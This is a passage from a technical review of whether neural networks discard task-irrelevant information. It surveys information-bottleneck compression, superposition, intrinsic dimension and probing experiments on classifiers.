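| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 |

Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the measured information first rises and then falls, even though the unit always maps different inputs to different outputs. Once the weights are large, the unit is *saturated*, meaning nearly all its outputs lie close to −1 or 1. In a layer of three saturated units, each unit mostly uses two bins, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations and about 3 bits of measured information. The 4,096 vectors are still all different, and the next layer receives their unrounded values, even when two outputs such as $\tanh(3) = 0.995$ and $\tanh(4) = 0.999$ share a bin.

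When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's own precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers, near the output, lost any information, and only near the very end. Compression also disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network when they spaced the bins evenly over each unit's weighted input instead of its output.

Coarse bins still measure something, because they ignore differences that may be too fine for a later layer to use. But nothing about the network determines how wide the bins should be. Saxe and colleagues point out that dividing one layer's weights by a constant and multiplying the next layer's by the same constant leaves a linear network's output unchanged but changes the information measured under a fixed amount of noise. Networks that give the same output for every input can therefore get different compression scores.

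### Compression without gradient noise, and learning without compression

If saturation causes the measured compression, the amount of compression should depend on the activation function. Saxe and colleagues reran the 2017 experiment with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit. The measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the networks still did well on test data. The researchers found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and with two other ways of estimating information. Softsign, which saturates at both ends but more gently than tanh, gave modest compression.

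Saxe and colleagues also removed the gradient noise by using full-batch training, which computes each update from the whole training set. Tanh networks still compressed about as much as before. The shift from consistent to noisy gradients also occurred in ReLU networks that did not compress. These results are hard to reconcile with the diffusion account, and Saxe and colleagues also find a gap in its reasoning. Random wandering spreads out the weights that different training runs would reach, but this does not imply that, within any one run, many inputs become hard to tell apart.

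Compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to generalise to new examples. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed substantially but still overfitted. Linear networks, which have no activation function to saturate, generalised well in one setting and badly in another, without compressing in either.

Another experiment by Saxe and colleagues tests, more directly than the argument about phases, whether training removes irrelevant information selectively. They trained a deep linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the answer and 70 were pure noise, and measured its information about each group separately. Information about the relevant inputs increased, while information about the irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell. The hidden layer's total information showed no compression, because the gain in relevant information hid the loss. The filtering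 also happened while the network was learning the task, so anyone looking for a separate compression phase would have missed it. However, the network was linear, and the researchers had to assume some noise in the hidden layer to get a finite measurement. The irrelevant inputs became faint relative to that noise but were not completely erased.

### Clusters of the same class

Goldfeld and colleagues added a small random number to the output of every hidden unit, during training as well as measurement, so that nearby activations became hard to tell apart and $I(X;T)$ could change. In their simplest example, one noisy tanh unit has to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output. As the weight grows, the outputs spread apart, and $I(X;T)$ could reach up to 2 bits if the inputs are equally likely. Then the outputs for −3,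 −1 and 1 merge near one end of tanh's range. The unit now only distinguishes those three inputs from 3, which leaves 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label.

The unit now keeps only the information its task needs, even though training never penalized it for storing more. It has to separate 3 from the other inputs to get the answer right, and the large weight and flat ends of tanh squeeze the other inputs together as a side effect.

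Goldfeld and colleagues then trained a noisy version of the 2017 network and found that its information about the input rose as the activations spread out and fell as they clustered. Most clusters contained inputs of the same class, so the network mainly lost the ability to tell apart inputs that needed the same answer. Adding a penalty that kept each layer's weight matrix close to orthonormal limited how far the layer could stretch its input and prevented most units from saturating. This almost eliminated compression, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the network trained without the penalty, test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing.

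Clustering can also happen without saturation. A noisy linear network compressed its inputs because its layers projected them into fewer dimensions. A small network with leaky ReLU units, which never go completely flat, also compressed its inputs. The researchers chose that network's starting weights to make the effect clear, so the example shows that such compression is possible, but not how common it is.

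In an ordinary image classifier trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues again saw images of the same digit move closer together in the later layers. But even when they kept only the sign of each activation, nearly all of 10,000 test images still had distinct patterns. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) develops this geometric view of clustering into a theory in which late compression follows from shrinking variation within each class. It applies the same idea to grokking, where a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

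### When the input determines the label

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also reported that the trained layers were very close to the *information bottleneck bound*, the most information about the label that any representation can hold for a given amount of information about the input. Even if the measurements were sound, being close to the bound would be weaker evidence of good representations than it appears. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that three problems arise in tasks where each input has exactly one correct label, as in most classification datasets.

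Changing $\beta$ no longer produces a gradual trade-off. For every value above 1, the label itself is a best possible representation, just as $a$ XOR $b$ is in the three-bit task. A researcher who varies $\beta$ to find representations with different degrees of compression will keep getting either the same representation or one that stores no information.

Trivial representations also reach the bound. Take one that is set to $a$ XOR $b$ half of the time, at random, and to 0 otherwise. It holds about 0.31 bits of information about the input and the same amount about the label. No representation with so little information about the input can hold more about the label, so this one is optimal in the bottleneck sense even though it is of little use.

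If a network's final output is nearly always right, every earlier layer must contain nearly all the information about the label, because later layers cannot add any. The layers can then differ in how much they compress the input but hardly at all in how well they predict the label. This is a problem for Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's description of deeper layers as striking a different balance between prediction and compression.

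Kolchinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the 2017 task had a random label by design. But they show that the same problems appear in approximate form when the input almost determines the label, as it did in that task, where it left only about a hundredth of a bit undetermined. These results concern what the bottleneck objective rewards. They do not rule out compression, and they would hold even if every layer's information could be measured perfectly.

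### Networks whose information is finite

Researchers kept looking for compression after binning was criticized. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fitted the measurement to each network's range of activity and found compression without saturation, though the amount varied widely with the starting weights. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) used trained decoders instead of bins and reported compression in image networks with ReLU-type activations. This result doesn't contradict the 12-bit argument, because a decoder measures usable information, which can fall even when mutual information cannot.

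Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the choice of bins by studying layers whose units output only 0 or 1. The information in such a layer is finite and, for a deterministic network, equals the entropy of the patterns the layer produces. It can still be hard to estimate, because with $N$ test examples the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, the value reached when every example produces a different pattern. For 10,000 examples the limit is 13.3 bits, and a wide layer's estimate will stay at that limit regardless of what the network does. They calculate that 10,000 examples suffice for about ten binary units and 800 examples for about seven, which casts doubt on several earlier studies of wider layers.

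The researchers trained 375 networks on the 2017 task and three image datasets. In most of them, the small layers lost at least a quarter of their peak information. In one MNIST network, a ten-unit layer ended with slightly more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, which suggests that it had reduced the images to little more than ten patterns, one for each digit. The network was still 96.8% accurate, so plain training had produced a nearly minimal representation.

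However, training did not follow the two-phase story. In the trajectories shown, information about the input was highest at the first epoch, when the random weights mapped the images to many different patterns, so there was no initial rise. One network trained on colour photographs compressed early, before it had learned much about the labels.

Compression did not reliably go with higher accuracy either. Nothnagel and Geiger compared the final information in a layer with accuracy across runs and strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For one MNIST design the rank correlation was −0.76, so networks that stored less tended to be more accurate. The correlation was positive for another MNIST design (0.78) and for one design on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images (0.86). They point out that a layer can lose information because it discards what is irrelevant or because it fails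 to learn the task.

*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the evidence for a compression phase as inconsistent. Some of that inconsistency comes from different measures, but parts of the dispute look settled. Training can reduce the information in small layers, sometimes nearly to the minimum. This reduction does not require gradient noise, and it is not a general explanation of why networks generalise. But the binary networks offer little guidance on how much information a wide ReLU network removes, because they are small and a unit with only two possible outputs discards detail far more readily than an ordinary one.

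### Weight decay, dropout and noise

Weight decay could push a network towards filtering in a simple way. Suppose a unit reads the useless bit $c$ through a weight $w_c$, and later layers ignore the result. The loss then gives no reason to change $w_c$, and plain gradient descent leaves it where it started. Weight decay multiplies it by slightly less than 1 at every step. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay coefficient $\lambda$, the weight after $k$ steps is

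$$w_c(k) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^k\, w_c(0).$$

If $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, less than 1% of the weight remains after 50,000 steps. The useful weights also shrink, but the loss gradient keeps increasing them again. $c$ never disappears completely, so in a noiseless layer the exact mutual information might still include it in full, though a noisy or coarse reader would no longer detect it.

The evidence is less clear-cut than the formula. Nothnagel and Geiger found that weight decay could increase compression, most clearly on the 2017 task and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. But in one MNIST design, to their surprise, stronger decay left more information in the layer and lowered accuracy. Part of the reason may be that a binary unit's output depends only on the sign of its weighted sum, so shrinking all its weights by the same factor doesn't change the output.

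Noise inside a network makes fine distinctions less useful, because later layers cannot rely on differences smaller than the noise. The network can respond by spreading important activations further apart, so noise does not necessarily reduce the total information. Goldfeld and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with different amounts of noise. The classifiers averaged 50 test errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The average rose to 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. More noise does not always produce more measurable compression. If the noise is strong enough to blur neighbouring inputs from the start of training, their later clustering removes no measurable information, and information rises as the classes move apart.

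Dropout cut the errors to 39. It also makes individual activations unreliable, but a network can compensate by storing the same information in several units. The MNIST classifier in which nearly every image kept a distinct pattern of signs was trained with dropout, so it evidently did not need to merge images of the same digit to perform better on new images.

### Large and small starting weights

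The size of the initial weights can determine whether the hidden layers learn much. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, review two ways a network can learn. In the *lazy training regime*, the weights start large and the hidden layer already mixes its inputs in many random ways. The network can then solve the task mostly by adjusting the final readout, and the hidden layer barely changes. In the *rich regime*, the weights start small and all layers have to change substantially. Learning is slower, and the hidden units develop features suited to the task.

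Elsewhere in this report, "lazy" describes a network that stores as little as possible, but in the name "lazy regime" it implies the opposite. A network trained in the lazy regime barely changes its features, so it keeps whatever its random starting weights happened to preserve, useful or not. In the three-bit task, such a network would go on carrying $c$ in its hidden layer about as strongly as $a$ and $b$. A network trained in the rich regime has more opportunity to discard information the task doesn't need.

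Flesch and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network saw images of blobs whose position varied in five steps horizontally and five vertically. A context signal indicated which coordinate the network had to report on each trial, making the other irrelevant. With large starting weights, the hidden layer reproduced the five-by-five grid of positions in both contexts. With small ones, the grid shrank along the irrelevant direction, and it shrank more when the initial spread of the weights was smaller. This is a clear case of targeted compression, because the direction that shrank depended on the context. However, the compression is a change in geometry, and a sufficiently sensitive probe could still read the irrelevant coordinate as long as the grid had not fully collapsed.

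What a network represents after training depends on its task as well as its starting weights. Flesch and colleagues also discuss a comparison of recurrent networks trained on different cognitive tasks. The networks' representations became organised around the task when the same input required different responses in different contexts, and otherwise stayed random and unstructured. A network may therefore filter its input only when the task would be hard to solve without filtering.

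## How cheaply networks store what they keep

An extra bit of information can burden a network in at least four ways. If the bit has to pass through a channel with a fixed set of symbols, it raises the entropy of the messages. It may take up another dimension of the representation. If no dimension is free, it has to share one with other information, and the two interfere. Training also has to set the weights that carry the bit, so the weights may have to hold more information.

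The number of units a network uses doesn't determine how many bits it stores. Copying one bit into a hundred units wastes units without adding entropy, while a single unit whose value has enough decimal places could hold thousands of bits in one dimension. Evidence that a network uses few dimensions is therefore not evidence that it stores few bits.

### Messages through a discrete channel

The clearest case of networks using few bits in total comes from *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019). Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of networks to solve a task together. One network, Sender, reads an input and sends a single symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. The other, Receiver, reads the symbol and gives the answer. The loss does not penalize the information in the message.

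In the game Guess Number, Sender gets 8 random bits. Receiver gets the last $k$ of them and has to output all eight. Write $Z$ for the full number, $R$ for the bits that Receiver already has and $M$ for the message. If the pair always succeeds, then

$$H(M) \ge H(M \mid R) \ge H(Z \mid R) = 8 - k.$$

The first inequality holds because knowing $R$ cannot increase the average uncertainty about the message. The second holds because Receiver works out $Z$ from $M$ and $R$ alone. With four bits hidden from Receiver, for example, the message needs at least 4 bits of entropy and could have as many as 8. A message that reaches the lower bound must also be independent of $R$, so it is targeted and on its own reveals nothing about the bits Receiver already has.

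Whenever Receiver lacked at least one bit, the measured entropy stayed close to $8-k$, so it rose with every additional hidden bit even though Sender's input stayed the same. Kharitonov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second game, where Sender saw two handwritten digits and Receiver had to name the class of the two-digit number they formed. They varied the number of classes from 2 to 100, which puts the lower bound between 1 and 6.6 bits. The entropy of the messages tended to stay near that bound and well below the 10 bits that the vocabulary allows, which suggests that Sender itself classified the image and passed on the label.

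Ordinary gradients cannot pass through a discrete symbol, so the researchers tried three ways around the problem in Guess Number:

- Gumbel-Softmax replaces the symbol during training with a noisy blend of symbols. A setting called the temperature controls how close the blend is to a single symbol.
- REINFORCE samples outputs and makes those that lead to a low loss more likely.
- The stochastic computation graph method samples Sender's symbols but trains Receiver with ordinary gradients.

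All three methods produced messages with entropy close to the lower bound. With Gumbel-Softmax, lower temperatures, which bring training closer to using discrete symbols, gave lower entropy. The other two methods included a term that rewards higher message entropy, but the entropy still stayed near the lower bound.

Kharitonov and colleagues analysed only successful runs, which may have biased their results. About 80% of REINFORCE runs failed, and if high-entropy messages made failure more likely, leaving those runs out would make entropy look lower than it was. The researchers plotted some failed runs and found message entropies both above and below those of successful ones, which counts against this explanation, though they showed only one failed run per setting. They also found that entropy usually fell during training if it started above the minimum and rose if it started below. They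 suggest that the need to coordinate keeps entropy low, because Receiver has to learn to interpret each distinct message Sender uses.

This economy is confined to the channel. For Gumbel-Softmax training, Sender's hidden layer had 10 leaky ReLU units for 8 input bits. Such a layer is invertible for almost any weights, so it holds all 8 bits even when the message carries only one. When the networks could send sequences of symbols, message entropy still followed the number of hidden bits, but it moved further from the minimum as the number of possible messages grew.

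### Features that share a direction

Most hidden layers have no fixed vocabulary, but they do have a limited number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a small network uses them. Their input is a list of $n$ features $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the features into $m < n$ dimensions and then tries to recover them:

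$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$, and a column of length zero means the network has dropped that feature. The importance $I_i$ stands for how much the feature matters to the task. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

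The left-hand sum falls when the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is the *interference*, the error from one feature showing up in the readout of another. In this linear version, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total of the two sums, and the network keeps the $m$ most important features.

The ReLU changes this because it turns negative values into zero. Suppose two features share one dimension and $W = [1, -1]$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only $x_1$ is active, $h$ is positive and the readout for $x_2$ would be negative, so the ReLU sets it to the correct value, zero. Errors occur only when both features are active at once, which seldom happens if features are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues use the term *superposition* for storing more features than there are dimensions.

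In this two-feature case, let each feature be active with probability $p = 1 - S$, and give the first feature importance 1 and the extra feature importance $I$. If the network drops the extra feature and always outputs its average, the loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If it drops the first feature instead, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. If it stores both in opposite directions, with no bias, the loss is $(1 + I)\,p^2/6$.

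| Share of inputs where a feature is active | Importance of the extra feature | Loss: drop the extra | Loss: drop the first | Loss: share | Best choice for the extra feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.203 | dropped |
| 90% | 2 | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.405 | own dimension |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.031 | 0.0017 | dropped |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.0025 | shared |
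| 10% | 2 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.0050 | shared |

For two equally important features, sharing is the best option when each is active less than 4/7 of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a range of importances and sparsities and found the same three outcomes, with sharp transitions between them.

Larger versions behave similarly. With five features of different importance in two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when features were always active. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives every feature the same importance, also distinguishes partial representation, where directions overlap but the network still leaves out some features, from full representation, where it keeps them all.

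*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this packing as compression, which is accurate in that each feature takes up less than a full dimension. The network uses the saved space to store more features, so it stores more information in total than it would if every feature needed its own dimension. Efficient packing therefore reduces the pressure to discard features.

The toy network's task is to reconstruct its input, so every feature with nonzero importance is useful by definition. A classifier's loss has no term that rewards reconstructing the colour of the sofa. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they found in the toy network carries over to real networks.

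### How many dimensions representations use

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe a layer's activations in real networks without losing much information. A layer may have thousands of units while its activations lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

Their method, TwoNN, uses only distances. For each data point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the data have dimension $d$ and are spread evenly at that scale, the ratio $\mu$ exceeds 2 with probability $2^{-d}$. That is half of the points on a line but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Given $N$ points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

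$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

Ansuini and colleagues applied this to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about 1,000 categories. The estimated dimension first rose, peaking at 100 to 120 in most networks, and then fell towards the output. In the last hidden layer it was between about 12 and 25, although these layers had 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer made fewer errors on test images (the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94). In an untrained network the dimension was flat across layers, and in a network trained on shuffled labels it stayed high in the last hidden layer.

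The low dimension estimates depend on allowing curved surfaces. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN gave an estimate of about 18 dimensions, but a flat subspace needed about 200 to capture 90% of the variance. The information would therefore still be spread over many directions for a linear probe or a linear next layer.

The rise in estimated dimension in the early layers is a problem for the method. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz functions, which cannot stretch distances by more than a fixed factor. Such functions cannot increase the true dimension of a set, so the rise must come from the estimates. The paper concludes that the estimates do not indicate the layers' true dimensions, or even which layers have higher dimension than others.

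The rise and fall in measured dimension is easy to reproduce, and *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) found it with three different estimators. The estimates therefore respond to some property of the representations, and *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives an example of what that property might be. If one coordinate of a surface is stretched enormously, points sampled from it look like a line, and the measured dimension is close to one. A layer that shrinks this coordinate again will raise the measured dimension without adding any information. This fits a conjecture by Ansuini and colleagues that early stages may remove dominant but unimportant variation, such as brightness and contrast. *Prune and distill* (2022) takes up the same conjecture after finding a similar rise and fall in the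 visual cortex of rats.

On that reading, the estimates may even contain slight evidence that the network favours what its task needs. But a network can make brightness faint without erasing it. The late fall in estimated dimension is ambiguous in the same way, because a layer can flatten many coordinates without destroying them. TwoNN measures the format of a representation at the scale of the distances between neighbouring images.

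### Compression in a network that parses sentences

Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, tracked how the format of representations changed during training. They trained small transformers to translate sentences into formal expressions, such as database queries, and recorded the encoder's vector for each word. They divided the range of each dimension into equal bins, calculated the entropy of each dimension separately and averaged the results into a score. The score runs from 0, when all the vectors fall into one bin, to 1, when they are spread evenly over the bins.

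Three further measures compare the vectors with labels such as the word or its part of speech:

- *Variation* is the entropy that remains among vectors with the same label. It is low if a word gets nearly the same vector in every sentence.
- *Regularity* is the overall entropy minus the variation, so it measures how much the label tells one about the vector.
- *Disentanglement* measures how little the vectors for one label overlap with those for all other labels.

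The medium-sized model trained on the larger dataset reached its best accuracy on the training data by about step 1,000. Until then, regularity and disentanglement increased for words and parts of speech. Afterwards, the average entropy slowly fell, and the vectors for different pairs of neighbouring words became more distinct. Accuracy on sentences designed to be unfamiliar began to improve then, but ended at only 7.6%.

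As Conklin and Smith point out, this resembles the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported. But the compression was modest in absolute terms. At the end of training, the medium-sized model's average entropy was still 0.953 of its maximum. Knowing the word lowered this only to 0.900, and knowing the part of speech to 0.936.

The larger models compressed more by this measure, but it averages how evenly a network uses each dimension, so it doesn't show whether larger networks store less about the sentence. Conklin and Smith compared models with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. If the smallest scored 0.95 and the largest 0.80, adding up the dimensions would give the equivalent of 61 full dimensions for the small model and 205 for the large one. Those sums aren't the true totals either, because different dimensions may hold the same information. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin,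 2025) extends this line of work to language models with up to 12 billion parameters, using a new estimator of entropy.

### Information in the weights

One might also expect a large network to store a lot simply because it has many weights. Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, explain why counting weights overestimates this. Pick a random setting of the weights from some fixed distribution, such as the one used to start training. Let $P$ be the probability that this setting fits all the training data. They define the information content of a typical solution as

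$$\mathcal{I} = \ln \frac{1}{P}.$$

If there are $N$ equally likely settings and $K$ of them fit the data, this equals $\ln N - \ln K$. For example, specifying one particular setting of a network with $2^{20}$ possible settings takes 20 bits. If $2^{15}$ of them fit the data, only 5 bits are needed to narrow the choice to those, because it doesn't matter which of them one gets.

The measure also bounds test error. For a proportion $1-\delta$ of training sets with $n$ examples and two classes, the average test error over all solutions is at most

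$$\frac{\mathcal{I} + \ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

With 10,000 examples, an information content $\mathcal{I}$ of 1,000 and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 10%, regardless of how many weights the network has. Bernstein and Yue show how to calculate $\mathcal{I}$ for infinitely wide networks, and report that the resulting bounds are informative and correlate with how well wide finite networks generalise.

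This total is small, but it measures the information that the weights must take from the training data, whereas $I(X;T)$ measures the information that a representation holds about a new input. A network that copies its input from layer to layer can have simple weights and still pass on all the information in that input.

### When spare capacity is free

A network that stores information efficiently may still store more than it needs. Deleting the excess helps only if it saves something, and it saves nothing when the information occupies a dimension that would otherwise be empty.

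The linear version of the toy model gives an exact example. Suppose the hidden layer has two dimensions, and the inputs are a useful feature $a$ with importance 1 and a useless feature $c$ with importance 0. Feature $a$ already occupies the direction $W_a = (1, 0)$, and $c$ starts at $W_c = (0.3, 0.4)$. The loss depends on $W_c$ only through the interference $(W_a \cdot W_c)^2$, so gradient descent shrinks the 0.3 to zero and leaves the 0.4 unchanged. The useless feature ends up at $(0, 0.4)$, where it no longer interferes with $a$ but is still easy to read. If a second useful feature occupied the other dimension, the 0.4 would shrink as well.

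Kharitonov and colleagues observed something similar in the version of Guess Number where Receiver already had all 8 bits. Sender's messages still carried considerable information about the number, although the minimum message entropy was zero. Receiver was ignoring the messages, since its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shuffled them among inputs. Sender's messages carried little unnecessary information when Receiver had to learn to interpret them, but that pressure disappeared when Receiver didn't need them. This counts against a general claim that networks minimise information, because a strictly minimal Sender would have sent the same symbol every time.

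Keeping $c$ can even take less information in the weights than erasing it. Suppose that the weight $w_c$ can take 256 equally likely values and that none of them affects the answer. Including $w_c$ then multiplies both the number of settings and the number of solutions by 256, so the information content stays the same. A network that reliably erased $c$ would need $w_c = 0$, and fixing that value would add 8 bits. Leaving $w_c$ wherever it started adds none, and this is also what tends to happen in the lazy training regime.

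Ordinary computers also do not penalize a network for storing more than it needs. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) contrasts artificial networks with brains, where maintaining a synapse takes energy. Conventional hardware performs the same operations whether or not a weight is useful, so engineers can make networks very large without making them efficient. The paper cites work in which researchers removed large fractions of the weights from well-known image classifiers with negligible loss of accuracy.

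Inoue and colleagues also compared standard training with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together and makes connections compete. On three datasets of video with sound, they estimated how much information about the input the networks kept for a given amount of information about the label. In their main comparisons of compressed networks, the Hebbian networks kept less information about the input than sparse networks trained in the standard way, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy. Standard training therefore kept more than the minimum in those comparisons. The advantage largely disappeared against shallow networks that used standard training but allowed only nonnegative weights, so the constraint on the weights may matter more than the learning rule.

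Networks could still filter out irrelevant information. Weight decay would slowly shrink the leftover 0.4 in the toy example, and noise could obscure it. Crowding in a layer also creates pressure to delete useless features, but that pressure can be very weak. In the two-feature example, sharing a dimension with a useless feature adds $p^2/6$ to the loss, which is about 0.0017 if features are active 10% of the time and 0.000017 if they are active 1% of the time. If ordinary classifiers behave like the toy model, widening their representations should let them keep more irrelevant information, and rarely active features should disappear most slowly.

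## Classifiers given information that their labels do not need

The most direct way to test whether a network stores only what its task needs is to train it on inputs containing information that its labels do not need, then look for that information in its layers. Researchers have done this with coloured checkerboards, strings of letters, faces and wildlife photographs, with conflicting results. After training, some networks contain no readable trace of the extra information, while others still hold it in their last hidden layer. Four differences between the experiments account for much of the conflict: the depth of the measured layer, its width, what the training objective rewards, and whether the network has to compute the extra information to reach the answer.

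### Information that is useful only halfway

In the checkerboard task that Kleinman and colleagues used, a network needs the dominant colour only until it has worked out the direction. With two colours, the dominant colour and the arrangement of the targets each carry one bit. The researchers trained a network with ReLU layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units for 100 epochs, without weight decay or other penalties. They fitted a separate decoder to each layer to measure the layer's usable information, which is the information such a decoder can extract.

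Usable colour information fell from layer to layer. By the end of training, the last layer held roughly zero bits of colour information and roughly the full 1 bit of direction information. The decoder results matched a plot of the layer's three units, in which red and green checkerboards overlapped and the two directions were clearly separate.

Harder versions of the task used 10 or 20 colours and the same number of directions, so that each variable carried 3.32 or 4.32 bits. For these, the researchers used a larger network, with a layer of 100 units followed by layers of 20. The last layer again ended with a lot of information about the direction and little or none about the colour. It had almost no information about the colour at any point in training, so these networks never passed the colour on to that layer, rather than passing it on and later forgetting it. The larger network was trained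 only on the harder tasks, so these runs can't separate the effect of network size from that of task difficulty, but they do show that the result is not limited to a three-unit layer.

The starting weights made a much bigger difference. Kleinman and colleagues trained some networks for 20 epochs to report the colour, then switched them to reporting the direction. Colour information dropped after the switch, but the last layer kept a substantial amount of it, whether the task had 2, 10 or 20 colours. In the two-colour network, red and green merged for one of the two correct directions and stayed apart for the other. This gives three clusters, which hold 1.5 bits if cleanly separated, half a bit more than the task needs.

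The longer a network had trained on colour, the more colour information it kept and the worse it did on new examples. Training on direction can therefore avoid creating a representation of the surplus variable, yet fail to remove one that already exists. These runs also reduce the concern that the decoders had too few training examples, at 1,250 each. Decoders of the same kind found the colour easily when the last layer contained it, so their failure on the other networks suggests that the colour information was largely absent there.

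The same group then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten numbered classes. The network had to report only whether the class number was even or odd. Because the numbering is arbitrary, a network can hardly answer without recognising the class, so class has the same role here as colour in the checkerboard task. In the last hidden layer, usable information about the class rose early in training and started to fall around epoch 100. By the end, it had fallen to the minimum needed for the task, which is whether the class number was even or odd. That layer has 512 units, so a wide layer can also discard information that the task does not need.

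Whether the class information fell depended on the training settings. It fell with batches of 128 images or fewer but not with larger ones. It also fell with starting learning rates of 0.05 and above, but with 0.01 it rose and stayed up. Accuracy on held-out images was 95.8% at the learning rate of 0.01, only slightly below the 96.5% and 96.8% in two of the runs where the class information fell.

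Kleinman and colleagues attribute this to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which is stronger with high learning rates and small batches. But weight decay, which these image networks also used, should produce the same pattern, because high learning rates make each step of decay larger and small batches mean more steps per epoch. With the published settings, a weight that had no effect on the loss would shrink to less than 1% of its starting size over a full run at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to about half at 0.01. The experiment varies noise and decay together, so it cannot separate their effects. Decay can't be the full explanation, though, because the two-colour checkerboard network discarded the colour without it.

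Other networks and labels gave similar final results, but training followed a different course. An image network of another design nearly reached the minimum. A ResNet-18 trained on the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100, each containing five of the 100 classes, also ended with little extra information about the exact class, but that information did not rise and then fall during training.

### What the loss asks for

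A classifier may need a detail under one loss but not under another. Suppose one patient has a 55% chance of an illness and another has a 95% chance. A classifier scored only on accuracy should predict "ill" for both, so it can treat them as identical. To minimize expected cross-entropy, it must report 55% for one and 95% for the other, so it has to distinguish them.

In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) builds a theory on this difference. He calls a representation *Bayes-sufficient* for a loss if the best possible output under that loss can be computed from it, and *Bayes-minimal* if it contains nothing beyond what that output requires. When the loss counts only whether the answer is right, that output is the most likely class, whereas cross-entropy requires the probability of every class.

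His test case has a sign $S$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and a strength $T$ from 1 to 5, all equally likely. If the sign is positive, the chance that the label is 1 is 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95%, depending on $T$. If it is negative, the chances are 45%, 35%, 25%, 15% and 5%. Guessing the label from the sign alone is right 75% of the time, and knowing $T$ cannot improve that. But $T$ does improve estimates of the label's probability. The best estimates from $S$ alone are 75% and 25%, which give an average log loss of 0.562. Using $T$ as well lowers the loss to 0.504.

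Sevetlidis then trained encoders on noisy continuous inputs in which $S$ was easy to see and $T$ was fainter. Half of the encoders learned to output the likelier class and half the probability. Each had either a narrow or a wide representation. Probes on the frozen encoders predicted $S$, $T$ and the pair, which is equivalent to predicting one of the ten probability levels. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over 30 random starts.

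| Training | Width | $S$ | $T$ | Pair $(S,T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | narrow | 100.0 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Class | wide | 100.0 | 31.3 | 37.3 |
| Probability | narrow | 99.9 | 27.6 | 47.7 |
| Probability | wide | 100.0 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| None | wide | 86.0 | 34.7 | 31.7 |

A probe that always gets $S$ right and guesses $T$ identifies the pair correctly 20% of the time. The narrow class-trained encoder barely exceeds that, so it kept the coarse target and almost nothing else. Training on probabilities raised accuracy on the pair by 26.6 percentage points at the narrow width and by 20.3 at the wide one. The narrow comparison is particularly useful because both encoders had the same capacity. The class-trained encoder kept little of $T$, which its objective did not require, even though a layer of that width can hold much of it.

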